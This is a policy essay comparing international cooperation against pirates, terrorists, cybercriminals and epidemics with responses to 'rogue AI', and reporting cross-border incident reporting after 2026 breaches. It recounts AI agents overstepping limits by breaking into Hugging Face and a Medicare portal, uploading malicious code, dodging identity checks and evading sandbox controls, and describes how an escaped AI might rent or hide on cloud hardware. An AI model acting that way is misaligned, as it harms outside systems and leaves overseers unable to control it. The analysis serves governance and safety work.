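# International cooperation against pirates, terrorists, cybercriminals and pandemics as a model for responding to rogue AI

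## Threats that belong to no state, and what counts as rogue AI

A stateless threat is a danger that crosses borders and is not an organ or agent of any state. Familiar examples are pirates, terrorist networks, criminal hackers and epidemics, which governments deal with through naval patrols, extradition treaties, sanctions lists and disease-reporting rules. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, became a new candidate in the summer of 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that another OpenAI agent had already got into an Australian government health website in June. Nobody had told the agents to do either. Governments now have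 to work out which of their existing measures, if any, would help against such agents.

### A law made for states

Most of international law consists of obligations that states owe one another. Under the rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set down in 2001, a state is responsible for the actions of its own organs and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not ordinarily responsible for what its other residents do. So when a private gang in one country robs people in another, the injured government has a claim against the gang's host state only if that state failed in a duty of its own. This is usually the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm other states.

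The legal remedies are also designed for disputes between states. Only states can be parties to a case before the International Court of Justice. A government can protest, demand compensation or suspend a treaty obligation, and each of these works through another government that has something to lose. A government cannot suspend treaty obligations toward a pirate crew, because the crew has not signed any treaty.

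Governments have mostly dealt with threats that belong to no state by treating the individual offender as a criminal under some country's law, then agreeing on who may make the arrest and who has to help. This works tolerably well when there is an offender. It is not obvious that an AI incident has one, and the answer depends on the kind of incident.

### Rogue AI and loss of control

From here on, "rogue AI" means an AI system taking harmful actions that no human directed and that its operators are not effectively controlling. The phrase appeared widely in the news in July 2026, when OpenAI blamed rogue models for the Hugging Face break-in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

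Several specialists dislike the term "rogue AI". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the agents did what their training had rewarded. He blamed lax sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test models. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the episode negligence. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has made a similar argument in court. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

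These critics have a good point about blame, and the definition is compatible with it, because an AI can go rogue through its developer's carelessness and without any agenda of its own. If a company's negligence explains the harm, that company can also be found and sued.

Loss of control is more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, uses the term only for scenarios in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts that definition for emergency planning but notes that the field has not agreed on one.

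Other definitions are much broader. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails is a loss-of-control event on a loose enough reading. Apollo Research found that some existing definitions include failures that already happen, while others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent systems.

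These different definitions lead to different counts of incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under the Safety Report's definition, the count would probably be zero, because no public evidence suggests that OpenAI found it extremely costly to regain control of any of those agents.

Apollo sorts events into three bands. A deviation causes harm without national-level consequences. Bounded loss of control causes severe damage that is hard, but not impossible, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has a five-level scale whose most important break, between levels three and four, is in a similar place. One of the scale's designers explains in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that this step depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

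### Misuse, overreach and loss of control

A government that has just found an AI in its networks needs to know which of three situations it is in.

An AI incident may be a case of misuse, in which a person directs an AI to do harm. If a thief has a model write malware, the police still look for the thief. The distinction between misuse and rogue AI is less clear if somebody sets an AI loose on purpose, a possibility the Safety Report takes seriously. Something similar happened in 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread through the early internet much faster than he had intended. A US court convicted him, but system administrators had to clear the copies off thousands of machines.

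In a case of overreach, the AI exceeds its instructions while its developer can still stop it. All the publicly known rogue AI incidents of 2026 were cases of overreach. Anthropic published an assessment of the best-documented ones, four intrusions by its own Claude models. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a package of malicious code to PyPI, the public site where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. Another model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped after concluding that the accounts were real.

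Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that its models had pursued a goal beyond the assigned exercise or tried to evade oversight. It also searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic was judging its own product, though the independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is less reassuring. Its models got round the controls meant to isolate them and communicated through unauthorised channels, and OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Even so, these were test runs that OpenAI had started and could end.

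A developer that does not know what its agent is doing gains little from being able to stop it. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from Hugging Face. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Bonta complains that the company has refused to describe the full set of incidents. The statement that every known case is one of overreach therefore depends heavily on what companies have chosen to disclose.

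Whether an AI is out of control also depends on whose control is meant. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. This matters for international cooperation because a foreign government whose servers an agent has entered cannot switch the agent off. Until that government finds the developer and gets an answer, it is in much the same position as if nobody could.

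Loss of control in the strict sense begins when an AI runs on computers that no responsible party controls. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told ABC News how this might happen. An AI could arrange to run on an outside cloud provider's hardware, either by paying for the service itself or by hiding among an unsuspecting customer's computing jobs. The developer could then no longer unplug it, and it could spread by hacking more machines or finding money to rent them.

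No such case is publicly known, but models have come closer to it during 2026. In February the Safety Report concluded that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. In May Euronews (2026) reported an experiment by Palisade Research, a US research group, in which models broke into computers, copied themselves and used the copies to attack further machines. The experiment showed why shutting down one infected machine might not end an outbreak, but Palisade had planted the security flaws deliberately, so it did not show that models could do the same against well-defended targets. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model got around an identity check. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, could not get the phone number required to sign up for one, and then found a disposable email service that PyPI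 had not blocked. By October, according to Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026), Anthropic was warning that models might be only months away from being able to spread themselves onto household devices such as televisions and smart ovens.

Gruetzemacher also counts accidental forms of loss of control, such as trading or infrastructure agents that interact too fast for people to intervene, or a society that has forgotten how to manage without its AI systems. Cooperation against pirates and terrorists offers few lessons for these cases. The comparison applies to what Gruetzemacher calls adversarial loss of control, and to the overreach that might come before it.

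### Which state may act

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people and events, and lawyers divide it into the powers to make law, try cases and enforce the law. A state can often make law about things that happen abroad if it has a recognised connection to them. Suppose a US company's AI, running on servers in Ireland, disables a hospital in Kenya without anyone telling it to.

| Ground of jurisdiction | What it rests on | In the hospital case |
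|---|---|---|
| Territory | The act, or its effects, took place in the state | Ireland, where the computers are, and Kenya, where the harm fell |
| Nationality of the offender | The accused is the state's citizen or company | The United States, over the company and any American staff; the AI has no nationality |
| Nationality of the victim | The state's citizens suffered the harm | Kenya, and the home state of any foreign patient |
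| Protection of the state | The act struck at security or vital government functions | Doubtful for one hospital; stronger for a ministry or a central bank |

Some crimes, most notably piracy, fall under universal jurisdiction, which lets any state try them without such a connection. Even without universal jurisdiction, three governments have a plausible claim in the hospital case, but there is no obvious defendant. No legal system treats an AI as a person who can stand trial, so on any of these grounds the governments could prosecute only the company or its staff.

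International law restricts a state's power to enforce its laws abroad more tightly than its power to make them. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule or agreement that permits it. Kenya can pass any law it likes about the attack, but that law gives it no right to send officers to Dublin to shut down a computer.

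Acting remotely in another country is almost as contentious as acting there in person. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to copy evidence from computers in Russia. US courts accepted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against an FBI agent. Acting against an AI with copies in thirty countries would raise the same dispute in each of them. Gruetzemacher expects that dealing with a system entrenched across borders will take either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

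### Four precedents

Piracy is the oldest of the four. Treaty law defines it, roughly, as violence or robbery for private ends by the crew of one private ship against another on the high seas, the waters beyond any state's territory. Off Somalia, where attacks peaked around 2011, the pirates also operated from a coast that no working government policed. The sea was too large to patrol closely, and when a navy caught a crew, often no country wanted to try them.

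Terrorist networks hide among ordinary residents. The al-Qaeda members who killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 had prepared in Afghanistan, Germany and the United States. Their budget was about half a million dollars, small enough to pass through banks unnoticed. The Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders. Governments have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism, so a state may sponsor a group that another state considers terrorist.

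Cybercriminals need not be anywhere near their victims. The ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000 infected millions of computers around the world within days, and investigators soon traced it to a student in Manila. Philippine prosecutors had to drop the charges because the country had no law against what the student had done. Most states have since passed such laws, but some still leave hackers alone as long as the victims are foreigners.

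An epidemic has no offender. A virus copies itself and cannot be threatened. SARS, a new respiratory disease, emerged in southern China in November 2002, reached more than two dozen countries within months and killed nearly 800 people. The main human obstacle is that the first government to detect an outbreak has reason to keep quiet, since other countries may respond by banning its travellers and goods.

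### The transfer test

Arrangements against these threats relied on particular features of each threat. Prosecution requires a person to arrest, and financial sanctions require money to freeze. Navies could board pirate boats on the high seas off Somalia without a coastal state's permission because those waters are outside all territory. The United States and the Soviet Union both put resources into eradicating smallpox during the Cold War because both feared it. Judging whether an arrangement would carry over to rogue AI means identifying the feature it relied on and checking whether rogue AI has it.

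The answer can differ between overreach and loss of control, as asset freezes show. An overreaching agent has a company behind it, with bank accounts and investors, so there is plenty to freeze. An AI that nobody controls may own nothing, though Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for its phone number, and Aguirre thinks an escaped system might get hold of Bitcoin.

The comparison can still hold when rogue AI lacks a feature that the other threats have, if something else serves the same purpose. Rogue AI has no body, but it needs hardware. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks and electricity supply among what an advanced AI needs to survive, and all of these are physical installations that people can shut down.

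Shared fear is harder to assess. The Safety Report records that some experts consider human extinction a plausible result of losing control of AI, while others think AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. Governments advised by different experts could reasonably disagree about how much sovereignty to give up to address the problem.

Nearly every computer a rogue AI could run on is inside some state's territory, so a foreign government that wants the machine switched off needs that state's consent.

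## How states report disease outbreaks to one another

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), 197 states have accepted a legal duty to tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, about dangerous outbreaks of infectious disease on their territory. WHO's members rewrote the regulations in 2005, after SARS.

### SARS and the old list of diseases

Before their 2005 revision, the International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report SARS when it began spreading in Guangdong province in November 2002. On 10 February 2003, WHO heard rumours of a deadly pneumonia there and asked the Chinese government, which confirmed 305 cases the next day. Officials kept understating the number of cases in Beijing until April, when Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists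 that the city's hospitals held far more patients than the government admitted. The health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their jobs that month.

The new regulations came into force in June 2007. They cover any event that could spread disease internationally, whatever its cause, and they allow WHO to act on information from people outside government. According to *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025), the revision's defining features included new duties to detect outbreaks and raise the alarm. WHO members are bound unless they object by a deadline, which is one reason almost every country takes part.

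### From a sick patient to a notification

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), each country runs a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Clinics and laboratories report unusual illness to national health officials, who decide whether an event might concern other countries. Under Annex 1 to the regulations, every government should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours.

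For the assessment itself, officials use Annex 2, a flow chart with the title *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. Even one case of smallpox, SARS, wild-type polio or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO. For other events, including illnesses of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
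3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours, even without a diagnosis. In early May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where four health workers had died within four days, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Those deaths were both serious and unusual, so the first two questions would probably have been enough to require notification.

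The 24 hours start only when the government has finished its assessment, and the article on notification sets no deadline for finishing it. WHO's (2023) compilation of proposed amendments shows that India, New Zealand and the United States asked for a 48-hour limit in that article, and that Russia and Malaysia asked for a similar one. The text that members eventually adopted has no such limit.

Political approval can also take time. Under the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British focal point seeks sign-off from the health ministry before it notifies WHO, even when a laboratory has confirmed a disease that countries must always report.

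### When a government keeps quiet

WHO may also use unofficial reports, such as those from doctors, journalists or other governments. Before acting on them, it must check them with the government concerned, which then has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. States must also tell WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours, about infected people or contaminated goods that have crossed a border. A country that receives a sick traveller can therefore reveal an outbreak that its neighbour has not reported.

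If a government refuses WHO's offer of help and the danger is great enough, WHO can share its information about the outbreak with other states. Under the 2005 text WHO "may" do this, and the 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should".

A government that reports early gets some confidentiality. WHO generally does not share a notification with other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that one of a few other conditions is met, such as the affected state lacking the means to contain the disease. The regulations contain no penalty for late or false reports, and WHO cannot send investigators into a country without that country's consent.

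### What an emergency declaration does

WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, which the regulations define as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults the affected government, then takes advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which should include at least one nominated by that government. If the government disagrees and 48 hours of consultation do not settle the matter, the question goes to the committee, but the Director-General makes the final decision.

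On 17 May 2026, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over the Ebola outbreak in the DRC and Uganda, two days before the committee met. He noted that no Director-General had done this before (WHO, 2026). The regulations allow a declaration before the committee meets if the affected governments agree, since the committee can then advise on the response.

A declaration leads to "temporary recommendations". The regulations define these as non-binding advice, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. In a typical set, published in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), WHO asked the DRC and Uganda to screen departing travellers, monitor each patient's contacts for 21 days and report new cases every day. It advised other countries against suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers.

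Governments may go further than WHO advises if they have scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would do. They must explain to WHO within 48 hours any measure that significantly disrupts traffic, and WHO can ask them to reconsider but cannot overrule them. An emergency declaration mostly attracts attention and funds. It does not oblige any government to admit a foreign medical team or contribute money. In the first days of the 2026 emergency, Tedros brought WHO's spending from its contingency fund to $3.9 million. That is very little for an epidemic, so most of the money had to come from elsewhere.

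### West Africa and COVID-19

WHO Directors-General declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024. The delay between the first signs of an outbreak and the declaration has varied widely, and so has its cause.

| Outbreak | First known signs | WHO learns of it | Emergency declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | November 2002 | 10 February 2003 | No such procedure existed |
| Ebola, West Africa | December 2013 | March 2014 | 8 August 2014 |
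| COVID-19 | December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | April 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 |

Most of the delay in declaring an emergency over Ebola in West Africa came after WHO knew of the outbreak. Guinea confirmed Ebola in March 2014, about three months after the first known patient died. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the epidemic out of control. WHO declared an emergency in August, after nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 showed that WHO officials worried a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their economies.

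WHO first learned of COVID-19 from unofficial and local sources. On 31 December 2019 its office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and staff in Geneva saw a post about the same cases on ProMED, an online service that circulates reports of outbreaks. WHO asked Beijing for verification on 1 January and received its first substantial answer on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to declare an emergency. Some members asked for a lower level of warning, which the regulations did not provide. Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, when the virus had already reached 18 other countries.

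An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020. It was more critical of the following weeks, when most governments waited to see what would happen, and it called February a lost month. Declaring the emergency a week earlier might not have made much difference, since most governments did so little after the warning.

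### What a country pays for reporting

The trade and travel bans that follow a report can be very expensive for the reporting country. Richard Cash and Vasant Narasimhan estimated in 2000 that Peru had lost about $770 million after reporting cholera in 1991, and that a plague outbreak in 1994 had cost India nearly $2 billion. In November 2021 South African scientists announced the omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days dozens of countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that those countries were punishing South Africa for its skill in genetic sequencing.

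*Concealing Disease* (2019), by the political scientist Catherine Worsnop, found that the prospect of trade and travel barriers helps to explain why states are slow to report outbreaks, as does weak surveillance. Better laboratories alone would therefore not ensure prompt reporting, because a government can detect an outbreak and still delay announcing it. Concealment is hard to measure, though, because the most successful cases never enter the data.

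WHO's advice against such barriers has had limited effect. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare counted 58 countries that went beyond its travel recommendations during the West African epidemic. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in the affected countries.

The same thing happened in 2026. The DRC announced its outbreak on 15 May, the day its national laboratory identified the virus. Two days later, in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO thanked the DRC and Uganda for their "frankness" and urged countries not to close borders or restrict travel. On 18 May the United States barred certain foreigners who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*, although WHO did not list South Sudan as affected that week. Uganda closed its border with the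 DRC, DW reported. On 31 May Tedros asked governments to reconsider, according to Tourism Update's *Countries tighten travel rules amid Ebola outbreak*, but the United States was still expanding its restrictions in July. The DRC's health minister, Roger Kamba, called the bans discriminatory but admitted that his country's first response had been inadequate, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

In its statement of 17 May, WHO said border closures had "no basis in science". It argued on practical grounds that they push travellers onto unmonitored paths and delay medical teams and supplies. That is plausible for a long land border with many footpaths, but it is too strong as a general claim, because New Zealand closed its borders early in the COVID-19 pandemic and had very few deaths until most of its people had been vaccinated. A ban can protect the country that imposes it while making the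 next government with an outbreak slower to report it, and the regulations provide no compensation to the country harmed by the ban.

### Whether preparedness scores predicted results

The regulations also require each state to build core capacities, such as surveillance, laboratories and emergency planning. Several scoring systems are meant to measure these capacities. The best known, the Global Health Security Index, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second among 195 countries in October 2019, but both later suffered heavy losses from COVID-19.

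The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates after adjusting for factors such as age. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable result in 2023. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, because countries with poor surveillance missed many COVID-19 deaths and so looked better than they were. After also adjusting for age, they found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, although the United States remained an exception. Some of Ledesma's co-authors had helped to create the index, but their correction addresses a real flaw in the earlier comparisons. The scores probably measure something useful, though they did not show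 whether a government would act on a warning.

### The 2024 amendments

COVID-19 led governments to propose more than 300 changes to the regulations. The United States started the process with its own package in January 2022. WHO's members adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025.

The amendments add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Tedros decided that the 2026 Ebola outbreak did not meet this definition. Each country must now have a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. WHO has new duties to help countries get vaccines, tests and treatments, and a new mechanism is supposed to help poorer states find money for their core capacities. A new committee of member states will oversee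 progress, but only in a "non-punitive" way. Members rejected a proposal for an early alert below the level of an emergency, the kind of alert some of the experts had wanted in January 2020.

Eleven states have rejected the amendments. Seven of them, including Germany and Canada, did so because their parliaments had to approve the amendments first, and they are expected to join later. The United States rejected them in July 2025 on grounds of sovereignty, and its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. The sovereignty objection has a weak basis in the text. According to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, the amendments "don't give WHO any new powers". Because of the rejections, different versions of the regulations now apply to different countries.

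### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

On 20 May 2025 WHO's members also adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty on preventing pandemics and sharing the means to fight them. Governments cannot sign or ratify it yet because, according to WHO, members must first finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

The annex is meant to give countries something in return for sharing what they find. Indonesia showed the need for this in 2007, when it withheld bird flu samples because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the agreement, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

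Negotiators were supposed to present the annex to WHO's annual assembly in May 2026, but they had not finished, and all members supported more talks (Health Policy Watch, *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*). In September they were still working on what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and which pathogens the system would cover (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026, written for the advocacy group Third World Network). After two more weeks of talks in November, the co-chair Tovar da Silva Nunes spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits (APA, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is the assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic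 Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

### Laboratories and governments

These rules don't help if nobody recognises the disease. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, the head of the DRC's national laboratory, told Michigan Public (2026) that the first samples in the 2026 outbreak were run on GeneXpert, an automated testing machine, on 30 April and came back negative for Ebola. More negative results followed. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that the standard GeneXpert test detects only the species of Ebola virus behind most earlier epidemics, and this outbreak came from another species, Bundibugyo. Officials eventually sent samples to Kinshasa, hundreds of miles away, where a broader test detected Bundibugyo. Officials put the delay in detection at four weeks, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

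By 18 August the DRC had reported about 5,000 cases. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) warned that the true number might be three to four times higher and that the epidemic could surpass the West African one. War, displacement and distrust of the authorities contributed heavily to the epidemic's growth, so a better test in April might not have stopped it, but it would have given health workers about two more weeks to respond while the outbreak was smaller.

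The government must also hear about the discovery early and pass it on. Laboratories in China had sequenced much of the COVID-19 virus by the end of December 2019. On 3 January the national health commission told them not to publish without permission, according to the Chinese magazine *Caixin*. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, released a full sequence anyway on 11 January, and the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Health ministries usually learn of an outbreak before foreigners do, because they run or regulate the clinics and laboratories that find it. Few governments have similar access to AI companies' records, and in the Hugging Face case even the developer had to learn from the victim what its agents had done.

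## How AI incidents are reported across borders today

In the Medicare case, OpenAI found out about its agent's break-in before the victim did. It had an internal record of the break-in four weeks before it contacted the Australian government.

### From breach to announcement

An agency called Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November 2026 the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these messages. It uses Australian time, so some of its dates are a day later than in other reports.

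OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website for health spending figures, early on 19 June. OpenAI was running it internally, without the safeguards of its public models. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog summary of OpenAI's statements and press reports, the agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures, so it tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site.

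OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident when it happened. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, it reviewed billions of earlier runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the incident. At 2.42 am on 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The email did not go to the agency's round-the-clock security centre. Staff checked the public inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.

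They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

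| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email to prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Prime minister's office to public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. Australia did not know about the breach until 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it internally. By comparison, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing a dangerous outbreak.

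The outbreak rules are a little weaker than the comparison suggests. OpenAI has explained that it meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and has admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A health ministry could also delay its report because its assessment was unfinished. If Australia copied the outbreak rule for AI, a company could still take a month to report. A deadline counted from discovery would have expired on 13 August.

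A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI itself did not know about the incident. The days Australia lost after the email have a simpler remedy, which is to give AI companies a contact in every government, like the focal points that WHO can reach at any hour.

### What the agent reached

OpenAI said in its email that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI reported "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials".

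OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, corrected the part about credentials. In it, the company apologised and gave a fuller account. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the model had retrieved credentials as well as internal files and aggregate statistics. The correction matters because an intruder can use stolen credentials to come back or to enter other systems. It also shows that early reports may be wrong. Outbreak reports have the same problem, which WHO addresses by requiring governments to keep sending information after the first notification.

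OpenAI and the government both say the agent did not take any individual's records. No independent party has confirmed this, and neither of them has released the agent's logs.

OpenAI's models also reached systems at three other agencies. At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, a public mapping tool returned configuration data and logs. At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and configuration data. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, they retrieved statistics that were apparently public. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), Marles had said that all three cases involved normal access to public information. The use of an exposed access key is hard to reconcile with that description, although OpenAI says it is unclear whether the Victorian data should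 have been accessible.

Even the Medicare intrusion is open to dispute. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived copies of the portal and found that its own code sent queries to a server address that required no login, so some of what the agent did may have been ordinary use of the site. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the incident amounted to a hack. After The Record published its analysis, OpenAI disclosed that the model had run commands and taken credentials, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

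### Australia's response

The government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation. It also ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies but did not publish the review.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the review's main recommendations. The review said the government should consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and explore protections for developers that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. The model for these protections is Australia's "limited use" rule, which restricts what officials may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack. The review also suggested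 a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model doing harm.

Albanese promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He has not said how many hours companies would have. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and companies have no new duty to report until parliament passes it.

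It makes sense to penalise companies that don't report incidents and protect those that do, given how often countries have faced travel bans after reporting an outbreak. The proposed offence could undermine this approach, because a company that reports within a day may be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. The protections would have to be clear about whether they cover criminal cases. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, and Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the proposed laws would have covered it.

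### What existing laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days. OpenAI has signed the code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

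| Rule | Time allowed after the company learns of the incident | Recipient | Due date for an incident discovered on 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 17 August, as a cybersecurity breach |
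| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable public authority | 27 August |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 15 August |

All these dates fall well before OpenAI's email, but the Medicare breach probably would not have triggered any of the rules. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Taking aggregate statistics from a website falls far short of that. The EU code is a closer fit because it includes cyberattacks, but the breach would have to count as serious. The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing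 on models that are not yet on the market, and OpenAI's agent was an experimental model for internal use.

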